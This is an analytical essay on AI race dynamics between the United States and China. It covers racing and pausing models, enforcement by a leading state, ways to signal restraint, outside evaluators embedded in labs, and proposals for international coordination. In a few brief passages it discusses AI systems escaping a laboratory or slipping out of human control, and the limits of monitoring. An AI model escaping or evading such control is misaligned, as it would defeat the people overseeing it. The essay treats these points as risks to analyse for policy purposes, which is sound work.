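Roussel and colleagues identify four possible outcomes. In Safe Harmony, both states pause, and in Preemption, both race. In Trust, each state does whatever it expects the other to do. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.

The table below applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race ($W = 1$) with low uncertainty ($\sigma = 0.1$). Its last two columns assume that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good. The gaps and calculated figures are illustrative.

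| Capability gap | Front-runner's chance if both pause | A race by both is stable if $C$ is | A pause by both is stable if $C$ is | Outcome at $C = 2$ | Risk of catastrophe at $C = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | below 8.9 | above 1.6 | Both race or both pause | 15% or 0 |
| 0.1 | 73% | below 4.3 | above 2.8 | Both race | 15% |
| 0.2 | 88% | below 1.4 | above 3.6 | Only the laggard races | 5.7% |
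| 0.3 | 95% | never | above 3.9 | Only the laggard races | 2.7% |

The third column shows why nearly level states have more reason to race. If two level states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one of them then races, the other's chance falls to 18%, so a state that distrusts its rival will race unless it thinks a catastrophe would be almost nine times as bad as winning would be good. A front-runner's chance falls only from 88% to 62% when the laggard races. The front-runner also has more to lose by racing, because a victory it would probably have had anyway would then carry a 15% risk of catastrophe.

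The laggard's incentives move in the opposite direction. If the front-runner pauses, a laggard that keeps racing more than triples its chance of winning, from 12% to 38%, while a state level with its rival would raise its chance by a smaller proportion, from 50% to 82%. The further behind a state is, the worse it must think a catastrophe would be before it agrees to pause.

In the bottom two rows, the leader pauses without any promise from the laggard, and the risk is much lower than when both race. But the second row is worse than the first if the two states could have trusted each other when they were level. A small lead removes the laggard's reason to pause without making the leader willing to pause alone. Export controls that gave the United States only a small lead could have this effect. Nobody knows how many months of lead correspond to a gap of 0.1.

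The results also depend on the uncertainty and the winner's advantage. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the 8.9 in the top row to 2.2, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the 8.9 to 5.9. So an enforcer that convinces its rival that losing would be tolerable achieves part of the reduction in danger that a longer lead would bring.

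*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that both sides race however terrible the catastrophe would be, because the catastrophe cancels out when each side decides whether to go first. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a state can make itself safer by being careful, because the risk depends on how careful the winner was. If the danger were the same whoever won and however they did it, a lead would not make a state any safer.

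A little experimental evidence supports the idea that laggards are less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect, although an idealised race is very different from a government's decision.

### What a leader does with extra time

A model with only one decision can't show whether a leader would keep its lead, use it up or extend it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and there is no danger while the most advanced AI stays within what that knowledge can handle. Once the AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and a wider gap never lowers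 the risk.

If the follower races, the leader may pause until either safety knowledge or the follower catches up, or it may race a little further before pausing. But if safety knowledge is far behind, the leader would lose so much growth by waiting for it, with the danger continuing in the meantime, that it races on. The leader can therefore be least willing to wait when its AI is furthest ahead of anyone's ability to control it.

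Whether the leader pauses also depends on what it expects to happen after the follower catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slightly ahead races because it can earn 0.3448 (in units of its starting profit) by racing at once, but only 0.3396 by slowing down until a rival that never slows down has caught up. At the same level of risk, it would slow down if it expected the rival to slow down too after catching up. Using a lead for safety means letting the rival close the gap, and an enforcer that gained its lead through sanctions or sabotage may be especially reluctant to do that.

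Faster progress in safety research, greater danger and more patience each make restraint easier to sustain in this model. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that hides its new AI models until release can build a longer lead before its rival notices, which makes cheating more attractive.

A country's lead is also different from a company's. The leading American companies' closest competitors are mostly each other, and slowing a Chinese laboratory does not slow any of them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled this domestic race. Each company gains the whole commercial benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. With three companies, a racing company accepts a month's delay only if it brings 33 times as much safety as would be needed under a common rule for all three.

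Gan's scenario uses a 75% chance of catastrophe for three racing companies, taken from a published forecast, so the absolute figures are illustrative and the differences between them are more interesting. The chance is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. It would be 6% if one rule set the same research speed for all of them. Gan constructs these figures so that adding a company raises the risk only by making every company hurry.

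The same formula also gives about 6% for a lone company, since it has nobody to race. Taken literally, this favors monopoly, because an enforcer that shut down every rival, at home and abroad, could be as careful as a coordinated industry. But this would require removing every serious rival, and enforcement so far has only slowed some foreign ones. It also assumes a monopolist would fear losing its own company enough to wait.

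A company that chooses to slow down alone achieves much less than the common rule would. In Gan's three-company example, if one company slows to the speed the rule would set, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement the rule would bring.

### How a lead can add to the danger

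Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this assumption, usually given as a reason to race, also makes the race extremely dangerous.

One danger is war, because China might attack an American project that threatened its nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid that risk. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The project might stay secret, which they think is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or China might expect to win, which would require a race so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

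Enforcement could make an attack more likely because it would leave Beijing less time to act before the American lead became secure, which is the risk Bauschard raised.

Katzke and Futerman's second danger is loss of control. They argue that an AI project is likely to overtake every other country's army and AI only if its abilities improve extremely fast. Methods of control would then have the least time to keep up, and failure would do the most harm because the system could defeat armies. The third danger is concentrated power at home. Whoever controlled the system, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the means for a coup. Enforcement might therefore protect other countries from a foreign dictator while making dictatorship more likely in the enforcer's own country.

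They also give an example of how a government could knowingly accept a terrible risk. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. Suppose it also considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China controls the system. A government that cares only about national survival will then go ahead.

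That example could also support enforcement, although Katzke and Futerman don't use it that way. If the United States could reliably halt the Chinese project, the 20% would disappear and national survival would no longer justify running the 10% risk. The American government could then stop as well. If it carried on at the same speed, it would be for the private gain.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if it believes the other will hold back too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race anyway. An enforcer can solve a trust dilemma with inspections alone, but would also need penalties in a prisoner's dilemma.

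Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. AI may improve in many small steps, none of which leaves rivals helpless. A state thirty steps along might dominate one at fifteen, but not one at twenty-nine. Rivals can also steal the leader's model or sabotage its project. If the leader tries to pull away by letting AI rapidly improve AI, it becomes more likely to lose control of the AI and have no advantage to use.

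Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the points that advocates of racing would give a state for each outcome, which are 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only the rival races. Racing is then better whatever the rival does. They reduce the 2 to 1 because a race by both is so dangerous, and the 4 to 3 because victory is worth less than it seems. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But on these numbers, racing still never does worse than holding back. It ties at 3 if the rival holds back and gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on their other points, that holding back makes the rival less likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own.

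Their argument about safety research is stronger. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour is of little use unless the developer can stop when it finds some, and a developer in a close race can't easily stop. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Both points count against racing and in favour of a secure lead, provided the leader uses it to stop and study.

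Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, also questions the value of a lead. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), he rejects Anthropic's claim that a government could field a new model's military abilities within weeks. He has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly through economies and armies. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He accepts that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development, but expects organisations would still need time to adapt.

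If Ding is right that adoption is slow, a few months' lead is worth less to the enforcer, so it has less reason to enforce and less temptation to hurry. But slow adoption does less to reduce the risk of losing control, because an AI could escape from the laboratory that built it long before any army learned to use it.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer, and cites a finding by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that fewer projects are not always safer. When each team knows only its own ability, adding teams increases the danger if ability matters little to who wins, but reduces it if ability matters a lot. He adds that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety, especially if devices built into chips prove useful for checking compliance with an agreement.

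### Two projects or one

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the surviving project. Suppose two projects each have a 10% risk of ending in catastrophe, and that the risks are independent. The chance that both turn out safely is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the total risk is 19%. Halting one leaves the other's 10%. In general, if the enforcer's risk is $p$ and the target's is $q$, halting the target makes the world safer only if the enforcer's new risk, $p'$, satisfies

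$$p' < p + q - pq .$$

These figures are invented for illustration:

| What happens | Enforcer's risk | Target's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both projects continue | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| The target halts and the enforcer carries on as before | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| The target halts and the enforcer uses its lead to take care | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| The target halts and the enforcer becomes reckless | 19% | 0 | 19% |
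| The target slows but cuts corners, while the enforcer takes care | 5% | 15% | 19.25% |

Half of the possible benefit in the third row would be lost if the enforcer's risk rose to 12%. The whole benefit disappears at 19%, when the enforcer's project is as dangerous as the two original projects together. Its risk would have to nearly double to reach that level, so the halt is worthwhile as long as the enforcer's project doesn't become much more dangerous.

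The enforcer's lead might raise the danger if the enforcer expects it to be short. A government that believes smugglers and spies will soon close the gap has reason to use its advantage while it lasts. The enforcer may also take over the target's customers and researchers, and so develop AI faster than before.

Slowing a project is much less reliable than halting it. In the last row, the enforcer halves its own risk, but the target responds by cutting corners, as the laggard does in Roussel and colleagues' Subversion outcome. The world ends up slightly less safe than at the start. This comparison assumes the target still finishes its system. If the enforcer finished first and could then stop the target from finishing, only the enforcer's 5% risk would count.

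The projects' risks may not be independent either. If both laboratories use similar methods, or one has copied the other's model, the same hidden flaw could ruin both. In the extreme case, they would fail together or not at all, so the total risk would be 10% from the beginning and halting one project would not reduce it. The benefit of a halt also depends on which project is more dangerous. If the risks were independent, at 30% for the target and 5% for the enforcer, a halt would reduce the total from 33.5% to 5%. With the figures reversed, it would reduce the total only to 30%.

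The arithmetic so far leaves out the danger of enforcement itself. If sabotage or a strike could start an equally catastrophic war, the chance of that would have to stay below 10% for the second row to improve on the first. For a careful enforcer, the limit would be about 15%. An export control is very unlikely to carry a risk near either figure, but an attack on a nuclear power's data centres might.

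### How leaders have used their leads

The models don't show whether a real leader would move towards 5% or 19%, and there is little evidence either way. In 2023 OpenAI, then the leading developer, promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI never kept the promise, and the company disbanded the team in 2024. Anthropic's decision this April to limit Mythos Preview to selected partners suggests the opposite, because the company gave up sales that a wider release would have brought.

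On 29 September, six American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if every company in the three-company scenario raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would also put more into making their models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Combining the same increase in safety work with a common rule would lower it to 4%.

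Better evidence would come from watching what a leader does as its lead changes. If a larger lead makes companies more careful, American companies should respond to their Chinese rivals falling behind by testing each model for longer, giving safety research a larger share of their computing power, and being readier to delay a release when an evaluator finds a problem. If they try to extend their lead instead, these measures will stay the same or get worse. The new American rule on remote access to chips may slow Chinese laboratories over the next year, which would offer a chance to check.

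The results would need careful interpretation, because more capable models require more testing whatever China does. Comparing companies could help. If the leading company tests for longer than the one just behind it, and the difference shrinks as the gap closes, the lead is probably the reason for the extra testing. But companies keep most of the necessary figures and their most advanced models internal, so outsiders may not know how large a lead is until the leader has decided how to use it.

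## Whether an enforcer can show that it is not seeking monopoly

To convince others that it acts for safety, an enforcer could give up its private gains. For example, it might share the technology behind its lead or accept the same limits it imposes on its rival. But those gains are part of its reason to act, so a state that gives them up will usually enforce less.

The three enforcers that each supplied 12 units illustrate how much less. Outsiders could not tell from their conduct how much each cared about safety. The next table removes half of each state's private gain, then all of it. The figures are again invented, and the example's application to AI is a derivation.

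| Concern for safety, $a$ | Private gain per unit, $g$ | Units with the whole gain | Units with half the gain | Units with no gain | Loss from giving up the gain | Loss from giving up the gain and still supplying 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4.16 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12 | 4.8 | 3 | 4.16 | 9 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 12 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.76 | 10.8 |

Removing the private gains makes the enforcer's motives visible, but even the top state then supplies only 6 units, half the amount that would be best for it and the two bystanders together.

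A state's announcement that it is giving up its gain proves little by itself. The state loses $a \ln \frac{1}{1-g}$ by doing so, and the state that cares least about safety loses the least, because it saves money by almost ceasing to enforce. Giving up the gain while continuing to enforce is more informative. As the last column shows, a state that does this and keeps supplying 12 units loses $12g$, which is 6 for the state that cares most about safety and 10.8 for the one that cares least.

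If the top state's gain is positional, the total net benefit is 17.82 when the state keeps the whole gain, 16.95 when it keeps half, and 15.50 when it keeps none. A compromise in which it keeps half therefore preserves about five eighths of the difference between keeping all of it and none.

The dilemma is also milder if suspicion makes enforcement more expensive. Suppose bystanders who distrust the top state sell chips to the target, raising the cost of a unit of enforcement from 1 to 1.5. The state then supplies 6/(1.5 − 0.5) = 6 units, the same as it would with no private gain and no distrust. Giving up a private gain increases enforcement whenever it lowers the cost per unit by more than the gain per unit. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, and the nuclear record leaves its size uncertain.

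### Which promises a rival could believe

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use highly capable AI to threaten their survival. They call this promise "restraint", although it limits how a state uses AI, not necessarily what it develops. They worry that a frightened rival might start a preventive war. An enforcer that had just widened its lead would face the same doubts.

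Their model has two states, a leader and a rival. The leader is either restrained or aggressive. Both states know the odds of each, but only the leader knows which it is. The leader first sends a signal, which may reduce its own payoff. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a war, which would harm both states. If there is no war, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it to dominate the rival. Only an aggressive leader gains from domination. The rival prefers war to being dominated.

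Suppose, with invented numbers, that war would make each side 10 worse off, and that domination would make the rival 100 worse off and an aggressive leader 50 better off. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of signal, which differ in when the leader incurs a loss.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Does it reassure the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Only if the penalty is at least 50 |
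| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on a show of good faith | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets in the hands of a third party | Only if it stands to lose at least 50 |

A sunk cost does not credibly signal restraint here, because it would not deter a liar as a costly signal usually does. A restrained leader would give up as much as 10 to avoid a war. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 60, because peace saves it the same 10 and also lets it gain 50 from domination. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained leader would accept.

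American chip makers' lost sales show that the US government is serious about slowing China, but they don't show that it isn't seeking dominance, because a government that wanted dominance would accept the same losses.

By contrast, a tied hand (a promise with a penalty for breaking it) can keep the rival at peace without revealing the leader's motive. If the penalty is 20, an aggressive leader still gains 30 by dominating. If it is 50 or more, even an aggressive leader has no reason to dominate, so the rival can stay at peace whichever kind of leader it faces. The promise would reveal the motive only if the penalty were at least 60 and an aggressive leader feared leaving its advantage unused at least as much as it feared war.

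Patell and Guest see two reasons why penalties that look sufficient today might be too weak later. AI could make the leader so rich and powerful that neither a large fine nor a bad reputation would matter to it. The leader's intentions could also change, through an election or because power changes the people who hold it. In the numerical example, the rival stays at peace only while it thinks the chance of a restrained leader turning aggressive is at most 10%.

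They assess several measures that Washington could start soon. Private assurances are easy to give, so they prove little, but regular talks reveal something about priorities and provide a place to negotiate stronger commitments. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, or have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could demand more say over first strikes, though it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-driven first strike might not meet either condition.

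The more speculative measures are stronger. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and agree that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. It could also try to guarantee that its AI systems will refuse to help with domination. But nobody knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and a model that refuses might still help to build a successor that doesn't.

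Patell and Guest conclude that it is very hard to reassure a rival that is sure the leader will get a decisive advantage and wants to use it. They are more hopeful about a rival that has doubts, and think several weak measures together might be enough to reassure it. Suppose a rival attacks if it sees at least a 10% chance of being dominated. It sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will get one, and a 50% chance that the United States would use it to dominate. The combined chance is 12.5%, so the rival attacks. If diplomacy lowers the last figure to 30%, the combined chance falls to 7.5%, which is below the rival's threshold.

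Enforcement has the opposite effect. If stopping the rival's project raises the chance that the United States gets the advantage from 50% to 70%, the combined chance rises again, to 10.5%. An enforcer therefore needs to offer more reassurance than a leader that got ahead without stopping its rival.

### Accepting the target's limits

Washington could apply the same limits and inspections to American companies that it wants for Chinese ones. How much it would give up by doing so depends on the kind of limit. Suppose American companies are twelve months ahead and both countries agree to work at half speed. The limit is the same for both, but Chinese companies would then need 24 months instead of 12 to reach the level American ones have already reached.

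A ceiling, by contrast, lets the laggard keep working until it reaches the same limit as the leader. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a ceiling, so it would give up the American lead. A ceiling is much better evidence of good faith than a common speed limit, because it leaves the enforcer with little reason to act except concern for safety.

Either limit needs inspection. IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. It recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity for verification. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification tools would let the two countries slow down without naively trusting each other. If the inspections are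 good enough, neither side has to determine the other's motives. The same is true for the rival in Patell and Guest's model once the penalty is large enough.

But the leader has to reveal a lot. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would need to know that the systems it has heard of are harmless and that there are no others, which could mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States to rule out secret data centres. Many of the verification tools are at an early stage, and one proposed type of chip that could enforce limits on what an AI system can do might need several more years of development. American developers also want to keep secret how their models work, because that information would help Chinese laboratories catch up.

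### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Close inspection was first tried inside American companies. Amodei called embedded outside evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, had begun to receive access much like an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, but Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

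The arrangement has already produced a public disagreement. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The terms have also improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though the company neither vetoed the review nor removed anything from it.

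A second METR assessment from November shows how having a lead makes it harder to offer proof. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the removals and describe the gaps. A Chinese official who reads the assessment still has to take much of the reasoning on trust, because the missing evidence is part of what keeps Anthropic ahead.

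Some critics doubt that the evaluators can check even the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to be proved false. More staff would not solve these problems. She thinks outside groups can be useful but that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature.

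Embedded evaluators burden the enforcer much less than a ceiling does, but they also prove less. They could report the figures needed to judge whether a company is using its lead for caution, but even a perfect audit of Anthropic would not reveal to Beijing what the American government intends to do with the American lead. Beijing would find evaluators from a neutral country more convincing, and Chinese ones more convincing still, but they would see the information that the redactions protect.

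### Sharing profits or technology

An enforcer could also share its gain with the target. If the top state in the first table passed half of its positional gain to the target, it would supply 8 units instead of 12. The target would lose 4 and get 2 back, so its net loss would fall from 6 to 2.

Stafford and Trager explain why such payments are hard to sustain. In their model, a leader and a laggard make uncertain progress over time, and some discoveries turn out to harm both. The leader could pay the laggard every year to stay out of the race. But as the leader gets further ahead, the laggard's threat to start racing again weakens, and the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

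A bargain based on sharing technology can work where one based on money fails. The laggard gives up one dangerous line of research in exchange for the leader's discoveries from others. Each delivery keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the bargain. The two sides also avoid duplicating research, and the laggard receives technology that the leader has already tested. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

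When small advances in AI are worth little, the leader can keep the laggard out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind. When small advances are worth more and the prize for finishing first is large, the laggard must be close enough to make the leader want a deal. In some cases, the gap between them must be neither too small nor too large.

A state that enforces through chip controls makes its own promise to share less believable, because the promise is believable only while the rival could punish the state if it stopped sharing, and the controls reduce the rival's ability to do that. Washington would also have to hand over some of the knowledge that it now accuses Chinese laboratories of copying. Sharing would reduce the enforcer's lead and its private gain, but in return the enforcer would get the rival's restraint, which sabotage or export controls might not achieve.

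### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose removing most of the lead at once by merging a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one that both governments would fund and keep ahead of all others. The laboratory would build one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The two countries would split the computing power needed to run the models roughly equally, because the best model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies of it.

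Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament because AI is too valuable for medicine, science and ordinary business. Under a simple agreement to exchange models, each government would give up almost nothing, because it could keep using the models it shared. But either could secretly build a better model and share an inferior one. If the joint laboratory is the best in the world, a government gains little from a secret project of its own. Goldstein and Salib describe the only sacrifice peace requires as "giving up a shot at ruling the world".

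Even counting only computing power, the United States would give up a lot under an equal division. If it had the elevenfold advantage over China that Anthropic's policy paper expects from tighter controls, and the agreement covered all computing power, it would have to hand over five of every eleven units. Such a division would prove more clearly than any other remedy that Washington was not seeking a monopoly over China.

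However, the joint laboratory would give other countries a new reason for suspicion. The two governments would have to hold back every competing project, including those of their own companies, to keep the laboratory in front. Both would gain privately from doing so, much as the superpowers shared an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else. Joint-product theory therefore predicts that they would enforce energetically against third countries, which might see the laboratory as a monopoly shared by the two governments. The proposal also depends on the laboratory using its freedom from competition to be careful. If national projects stayed close behind, it would have to hurry to keep its lead.

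### Common rules and the Manchester Compact

Rules that many countries write together could limit an enforcer's freedom to choose its targets. The most prominent current proposal comes from Britain, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered in September as an honest broker for a global agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out the "Manchester Compact" that Burnham hopes to agree during Britain's G20 presidency next year.

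The compact has four parts. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. And AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

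These rules would apply equally to developers in California and Hangzhou, which addresses one complaint about the present chip controls. But the four parts don't limit the pace of development, and the announcement includes no penalties. A government could accept all four and keep its whole lead, so signing would be little evidence that it isn't seeking monopoly. Signing would still tie its hands loosely, in Patell and Guest's terms, because reporting and independent checks could make later violations easier to see, and a state that ignored the rules after signing would lose some reputation.

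Britain's position is awkward too. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

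In reply to Amodei, the Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a stronger proposal, which is to let a body working with the United Nations certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. This body would have legitimacy beyond any single coalition. An enforcer acting on its orders could not easily pick targets for profit. The enforcer would also have to obey if the body restricted one of the enforcer's own companies, and the great powers have resisted such authority since the argument over vetoes in the Baruch Plan.

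### Payment by bystanders

If an enforcer gives up its private gain, the countries it protects could pay it to continue. In the original example, State 1 has $a = 6$ and supplies 6 units without a private gain. If States 2 and 3 together pay it 0.5 for every unit above 6, each further unit costs State 1 only 0.5, so it continues until 6/$Q$ = 0.5, at 12 units. The payment replaces the private gain exactly, and the target suffers no positional loss.

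The bystanders pay 0.5 × 6 = 3 in total. Doubling the enforcement is worth 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, to each of them, so their combined benefit of about 4.2 exceeds their payment. State 1 is better off as well. But it is difficult to get both bystanders to pay, as the next table shows. In the table, each bystander either pays 0.25 for every unit above 6 or pays nothing.

| | Neither pays | Only State 2 pays | Both pay |
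|---|---|---|---|
| Units State 1 supplies | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Improvement for State 1 | 0 | 0.23 | 1.16 |
| Improvement for State 2 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Improvement for State 3 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

State 2 would rather pay alone than have nobody pay. But if State 2 pays, State 3 improves its position by 0.86 if it keeps its money and by only 0.58 if it pays too. Each would therefore prefer that the other paid, so the free-riding problem has moved from enforcement to paying for it. Enforcement is likely to stop at 8 units unless the two states bind themselves to contribute together. With 190 bystanders instead of two, many would be too small to notice the effect of their own payment.

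States do sometimes help pay for another state's military action. The US Defense Department put the cost of the 1991 Gulf War at about $61 billion, of which other countries contributed about $54 billion. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which had the most to lose, paid the largest amounts, and Japan and Germany paid billions under heavy American pressure. But that war was a response to a visible invasion, and governments that doubt the danger of superintelligence will be harder to persuade.

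Although a state accused of seeking monopoly has reason to exaggerate its concern for safety, a state negotiating a payment has reason to hide that concern, because bystanders will pay more to one that would otherwise do little. State 1 would gain by pretending that it would supply only 1.2 units on its own, like the least safety-minded enforcer in the first table, and asking for payment for everything beyond that.

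The bystanders would also have to be sure that State 1 no longer had its private gain. If it secretly kept a gain of 0.5 per unit and also collected their 0.5, each further unit of enforcement would cost it nothing, and it would keep enforcing long after the danger had passed.
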